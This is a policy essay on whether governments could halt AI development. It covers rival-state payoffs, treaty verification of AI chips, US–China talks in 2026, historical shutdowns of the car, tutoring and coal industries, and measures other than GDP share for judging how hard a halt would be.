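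Some people doubt that leaders would be this cautious. One participant in an online discussion guessed that governments would go ahead if they could convince themselves that the risk of extinction was below about 20 percent. Most powerful people are over 50, and the participant thought they might gamble on AI producing medicine that would save their lives. Governments might also continue in secret after a treaty banned private research, because the winner could control the future. Another participant replied that most people would refuse even a 5 percent risk of destroying the world in exchange for better lives.

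In the model, a leader who would race against a halted rival at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe must value the catastrophe at −1 or higher, where halting while the rival races is worth 0. Such a leader would have to think losing the race was nearly as bad as extinction. That view is hard to defend, though leaders who fear a rival enough may well hold it.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

A state that halted AI would need to know whether its rival had stopped too, but a company can hide a training run among a data centre's ordinary work. The two states would need verification, meaning ways to check that each is keeping to an agreed limit.

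Verification can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states have agreed to halt and one cheats. If the other discovers this early enough to resume racing, the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. If the chance of discovery is *q*, cheating is worth

4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*

Once *q* exceeds one third, this is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. On these numbers, inspectors could miss most violations and still deter them. But they would have to find violations quickly, because discovery does not deter cheating if the cheat is already too far ahead for others to catch up.

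The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to the United States and China, which would form an executive council that other states could join later. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how owners used them. They would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spies. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the excess at a monitored site.

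If each chip performs 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24. A hundred such groups in different buildings could in theory reach it together in 18 days. Slow connections between them would make this harder, but people who design verification methods still worry about it a great deal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments might check on each other. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if both governments let them in. A chip's response times to servers around the world could also show where it is. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so manufacturers would first have to make chips much harder to tamper with.

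Telling training apart from ordinary use is harder. One promising method is to let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but give them only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The chips could still send text answers to customers, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. A secure processor that monitored each chip might take less than two years to design and test.

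The study concludes that verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, but that the vast majority of methods need years of research first. Its estimates also assume "substantial political will", meaning committed support from key decision-makers. It is therefore good evidence that governments could check on each other if they were determined to, but it can't show that they would be. An emergency might supply the will, as it did in 2020, but it wouldn't supply the missing technology. Any government can close a restaurant with a notice and a police officer, but governments that agreed to halt AI next month would have to rely mainly on inspectors inside each other's data centres, and each would worry about spying.

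Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building the means to halt before governments agree to use them. They call this an "Off Switch" and argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want one to be possible. They also describe a scenario in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. These threats would make racing alone less attractive even without a treaty, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in that scenario as high.

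### How long the leader could stop alone

A state that is ahead can stop for a while without losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the US lead at six to seven months.

Most of the first lockdowns in 2020 lasted two or three months, and an American halt of that length would probably leave the country still ahead. McCluskey's two-year pause would last several times longer than the American lead. The decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind would be impossible without China, and they think even an American–Chinese agreement would last only a couple of years if other countries were free to continue.

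ChinaTalk argues that America's AI lead over China is more secure than it looks, because Chinese companies rely on American progress. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have shown to work and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. Each improvement also takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last one, and China is short of chips.

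This is a good argument for a slowdown but a weaker one for a halt. ChinaTalk considers limits on computing power or research methods, which it expects to reduce the United States' lead but not eliminate it, and longer delays before companies release new models. Under a complete ban on training, existing American models would stay on sale, and Chinese companies could keep learning from them until they had nearly caught up. After that, they would have to advance on their own. If they advanced at half their usual speed throughout, they would need about 13 months to close a gap of six and a half months. Between six months and a year seems more likely, because they could copy American models for most of that time.

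Chip restrictions might lengthen this. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

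Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts delay but rejects a halt. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of the estimated American lead, and proposed legal limits on how quickly companies use powerful models to develop more advanced ones. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that the danger called for a ban. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, but an American law couldn't bind Chinese companies in China.

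A leading country also has trouble turning a short halt into an agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States would have to use threats to get such a deal. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. Each government could therefore object that a halt favoured the other.

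### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Both governments said the next exchange would be by the end of November.

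The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what either side may train. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow. In his view, China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it less reason to accept a halt.

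Bessent set slightly larger aims in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If inspectors from both countries learned to test models the same way, that could eventually help with verification.

President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on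 human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

This was probably the easiest kind of agreement to reach, because neither side wants a machine to start a war by mistake and neither has to give up progress in AI to prevent it. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". A halt would require both governments to stop competing, and neither has offered to.

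Trump's remarks fit the first payoff table. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him saying "whoever wins SI wins". Anyone who believes that will want to race whether or not China does, and would want to even if AI were a tiny industry. But Trump also told a reporter that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The industry's size seems to matter to him too, even if the rivalry with China would be enough to stop him from ordering a halt.

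## What to measure instead of share of GDP

If share of GDP doesn't settle whether a government can halt an industry, anyone tracking whether an AI halt is still possible needs to measure something else. The lockdowns are a poor guide to what to measure, because they closed dozens of industries at once and for only a few months. Attempts to stop a single industry are a more useful guide.

### Detroit in 1942

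The American government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Americans had spent $2.83 billion on motor vehicles and parts in 1940, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Personal consumption expenditures*. Figures in NBER's *The National Product and Its Composition* imply a gross national product (a measure similar to GDP) of about $93.5 billion in the year to June 1940. Spending on cars was therefore about 3 percent of output, slightly more than the 2.4 percent that the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The comparison is rough because it uses the full retail price of cars and leaves out vehicles that businesses bought.

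The government had already spent well over a year trying to persuade the carmakers to switch to military work, with little success. Wanek (2026) reports in *Arsenal in Transition* that only 8 percent of the 516,062 people the industry employed in 1940 had moved to defence production. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who ran the government's production office, got the companies to agree to cut output by about a fifth from August. They agreed partly because the cut was temporary and started from record output, so it would hardly affect sales. A rival agency then announced a 50 percent cut, and after much argument Knudsen imposed one of 43 percent.

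After Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which gave President Roosevelt the legal power that Knudsen had lacked. Roosevelt set up a War Production Board, and at its first meeting the board banned companies from making more passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas. More than 400 car dealers met with a House committee and got the starting date moved from 15 January to 2 February, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942). *The Auto Industry Goes to War* dates the last cars to 22 February. The companies built no more for over three years.

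The carmakers received military contracts instead. By July 1942 about 95 percent of the industry was doing defence work, much of it in factories the government had paid for. Time later reported that Detroit employed 505,000 people making arms, slightly more than its peak of 498,000 making cars. Roosevelt also asked Congress for $300 million to support workers who lost their jobs during the changeover, according to Papers Past's *War Industries*. The 44,000 car dealers did much worse. Time's *New Cars for Sale* (1942) put the number of cars available that year at 9 percent of the previous year's sales.

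So a government at war with rival states halted an industry larger than AI investment is now. But the war made this easier, because the government needed huge quantities of weapons and could pay the carmakers to build them. An AI halt would mean giving up something a government might want to use against its rival, and the government would have no equally large order to offer the companies.

Governments should also be cautious about relying on an industry's own estimate of what a halt would cost. In 1941, estimates of how much of the car industry's plant could switch to war production ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the carmakers' own were near the bottom. The carmakers became more optimistic once they could no longer make cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they deliberately misled anyone, but AI companies would have the same reason to be pessimistic about a halt.

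### Tutoring in China

On 24 July 2021 the Chinese government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in academic subjects up to the ninth grade. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of the industry's size in 2019, $100 billion and $200–300 billion. China's GDP that year was about $14.3 trillion, so tutoring was 0.7 to 2.1 percent of it. The South China Morning Post reported in *Dreams die young for China’s private tutors as jobs vanish* that the industry employed more than 10 million people, or about 1.3 percent of Chinese workers, which is within the same range.

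The Communist Party's central office and the cabinet's office jointly issued the ban, which took effect the same day, according to WilmerHale's *China Releases “Double Reduction” Policy in Education Sector* (2021). Leading tutoring companies lost about 60 percent of their share value that day. Zou (2021), in *Deadline set for tutoring institutions to register as non-profits*, reported that firms had until the end of the year to convert to non-profits and couldn't enrol students or charge fees until they did. Within a year the number of registered tutoring institutions had fallen by more than 90 percent.

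Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Biting the hand that teaches*, found that tutoring firms' online job advertisements fell by 89 percent in four months. Arts and sports tutoring, which the government wanted to expand, also shrank, partly because the same people often owned academic tutoring businesses. The researchers estimate a national loss of 3 million jobs, but their data are advertisements, so "job openings", the term used in their summary, *The Economic Toll of China’s Tutoring Ban* (2025), is more accurate. They recommend "credible transition support" for workers in any similar reform. Some dismissed tutors got a payment from their employer, but there seems to have been no national scheme comparable to furlough.

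The ban destroyed the tutoring companies but did not end tutoring. Liu and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 mothers and found that in cities that enforced the ban more strictly, more children had tutoring and families spent more on it, mostly because parents hired individual tutors. Children in the poorest quarter of households fell behind because their parents couldn't afford to do the same. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and mothers had to recall spending from as far back as 2019, but the result is plausible because officials can inspect tutoring companies much more easily than lessons in private homes.

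### Coal in Germany

German coal is a much smaller industry that has taken far longer to close. The government subsidized hard-coal mines for decades after they could no longer compete with imports, and the last one shut in December 2018. About 20,000 people, or 0.04 percent of German workers, then still worked in lignite (brown coal) mines and the power stations next to them. The electricity from those power stations was worth roughly 0.1 percent of GDP at wholesale prices.

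In 2018 the German government appointed a commission on ending coal power, with members from unions, energy companies, coal regions and environmental groups. Parliament passed a law in 2020 that allows coal power to continue until 2038 at the latest. The state promised up to €40 billion for the coal regions and about €4.35 billion for the two main lignite companies. The regional money alone comes to €2 million for every lignite job, though much of it pays for projects such as railways and research institutes.

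Lignite's share of GDP does not reflect its strong unions, the concentration of its jobs in a few regions that had little other industry, or Germany's dependence on it for electricity. Lignite generated nearly a fifth of the country's electricity in 2019, so closing the industry quickly would have risked shortages.

| | American cars | Chinese tutoring | German lignite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | 3% of GNP | 0.7–2.1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP |
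| Speed | 11 weeks from Pearl Harbor, after partial cuts | About 5 months to convert or close | Up to 18 years from the law |
| Power used | Wartime executive order | Party and cabinet directive | Act of parliament after negotiations |
| Who received money | Carmakers, through military contracts | Some tutors, from employers | Companies and regions |

The largest industry stopped fastest and the smallest is taking longest, the reverse of what a size threshold predicts. But three cases that differ in almost every respect are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of war, dictatorship or compensation, so they don't show that large industries are easier to stop. Germany also never treated coal as an emergency on the scale of Pearl Harbor, and might have closed the industry much faster if it had.

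These cases are also easy to find because governments went through with the closures. Ministers must often have considered closing an industry, decided it was too big, and left little record of the discussion. If so, a list of famous closures makes size look less important than it is. The cases can still refute a claim that something never happens, since a government has stopped an industry worth about 3 percent of output and a tiny industry has avoided closure for decades.

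### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) is a more systematic attempt to say what should be tracked. It lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped propose the "Off Switch", assumes a regime like the draft treaty's, with a limit on the computation used for training. The 15 ways fall into four groups.

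| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Owners evading chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer running times | Training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate autonomously | | |
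| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; states refusing verification; weak enforcement |

Better algorithms are almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a published method. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 operations to train today, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. The time until someone could train it within the limit is

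log(100) ÷ log(3) = 4.2 years

at the slow rate, and 1.1 years at the fast one. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

A dangerous model is hard to get rid of once it has been trained, because it is a file. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Even a company that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a foreign government. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. If someone released a dangerous model, governments would have to watch almost every small cluster of chips in the world to stop people from running it.

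People who think AI is becoming too large to halt mostly worry about dependence on AI and the power of AI companies. Barnett rates dependence as difficult to reverse and company power as reversible, so on his account the political obstacles are not the most permanent. If a dangerous model leaked, a government could lose its chance to halt AI while AI was still a small part of the economy.

But something rated reversible can still do lasting harm. Barnett rates states' refusal to accept verification as reversible, yet he thinks it could directly lead to the development of a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to reverse. Company influence can do similar damage by delaying a halt for a few years. His ratings are one researcher's judgements, and his institute wants a halt, so they are more useful as a list of things to watch than as measurements.

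Barnett also argues that nobody can identify a clear point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to test whether it could produce a dangerous successor by itself. A government might discover only afterwards that it had gone too far. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few factories, developing ways to monitor chips, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. None of this would halt AI, and he expects it to be relatively cheap.

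If a government can't recognize the last moment when it could safely halt an industry, it has good reason to collect information now. This uncertainty doesn't help much in deciding when to order a halt, because it could be used to argue for an immediate halt on any day. It also counts against a threshold based on share of GDP, which would give officials a precise number for something they can't measure precisely.

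### Five things to record

A government could learn more from five other measures. Each should be assessed for a specific order, because a ban on training would give very different results from an order to switch off existing systems.

The first thing to measure is how far the losses would fall on organized groups. Officials could estimate the share of the first year's losses that the ten biggest losers would bear, and how much those losers spend on lobbying. They should subtract whatever the losers would gain. In 1942 the president of the car workers' union, whose members had arms factories to go to, called rapid conversion to war production the nation's most important task, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*.

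Officials should also count the essential services that would fail within a month and have no substitute. This count helps estimate how much pressure there would be to cancel an order soon after issuing it. German ministers had to worry about electricity, while Chinese officials could close tutoring companies knowing that schools would still open. The count is probably zero today for a ban on AI training. To get the count for an order to switch AI systems off, someone would have to ask hospitals, banks and power companies what they use AI for and whether their staff could still do the work without it.

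A third measure is how much of the industry's present business could continue during a halt. Barnett wants existing systems to stay in use partly because that makes a halt politically easier. He warns that keeping them in use depends on monitoring that rival states trust. Without that trust, the states might have to switch their chips off altogether and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The share of business that could continue might then fall from nearly all to nothing, with no change in the size of the industry.

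The fourth measure is the cost of compensation. It should include only the people the government would feel obliged to pay, and officials should compare it with how much the government could borrow. Germany could afford €2 million per lignite job because there were so few jobs. Supporting China's 10 million tutoring workers would have cost far more, and a government that had to win elections might have found it harder to leave that to their employers.

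Finally, the government needs to know how many sites it would have to monitor. Of the five measures, this is the closest to Barnett's concerns and the most likely to change quickly. He notes that relatively few large data centres now hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Chip sales to small buyers, smuggling and better training methods would all raise the number of sites that could break the limit.

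### Two industries worth 2 percent of GDP

Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion, of which developing and selling AI models accounts for $20 billion and road haulage for another $20 billion. The government considers banning the training of new models and, separately, taking all lorries off the road.

| | AI, training ban | Haulage, full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 2% | 2% |
| Part of the loss borne by the ten biggest losers | 90% | 15% |
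| Essential services that fail within a month | None | Food, fuel and medical supplies |
| Present business that continues | 60% | None |
| Cost of paying 80% of lost wages for a year | $1.2 billion | $8 billion |
| Sites to monitor | 15 data centres | 30,000 depots |

The wage figures assume that 10,000 AI workers earning $150,000 and 250,000 haulage workers earning $40,000 would lose their jobs:

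10,000 × $150,000 × 0.8 = $1.2 billion

250,000 × $40,000 × 0.8 = $8 billion

Stopping the lorries would be far harder than stopping the AI companies on four of the five measures. Shops would run out of food within days, and the government would have to give in. But the AI companies might be better at preventing an order, because a few owners would bear nearly all the loss and could easily afford lobbyists. Adding the five measures into one score would hide this difference. A government that fears lobbyists will block its order should focus mainly on the first measure, and one that fears it will fail to enforce the order should look at the last.

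Suppose four years pass and the AI industry is still worth 2 percent of GDP. Training methods have improved so much that 1,500 sites, up from 15, could train a dangerous model. Hospitals have come to rely on a model that turns out to be dangerous, so the government would have to switch it off as well as ban training. Someone who tracked only share of GDP would not see that a halt had become much harder.

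### What size still tells a government

Size still matters for the damage to the wider economy. An industry worth 5 percent of GDP can't stop overnight without a serious risk of recession, even if it has few lobbyists, while one worth 0.1 percent almost certainly can. Size also affects some of the other measures, because a larger industry usually has more workers to compensate and more money to spend on lobbying. In the United States, a court is also more likely to require an explicit law before an agency can close a larger industry.

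A rapid rise in AI's share of GDP would also be a reason to check the other measures again. Barnett expects the visible harm from restraining AI to grow as people build it into the economy, the armed forces and daily life, and as investors commit money expecting progress to continue. GDP share is useful as a prompt because spending figures come out every quarter, while nobody regularly publishes a count of the hospitals that couldn't manage without AI.

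The useful figure is the share of GDP that a particular order would stop. In the invented country, the training ban would stop 40 percent of an industry worth 2 percent of GDP, so the direct loss would be 0.8 percent of GDP. If the lorries were stopped, the direct loss would be the full 2 percent, and the total would be far higher once the shops and factories they supply had to close.
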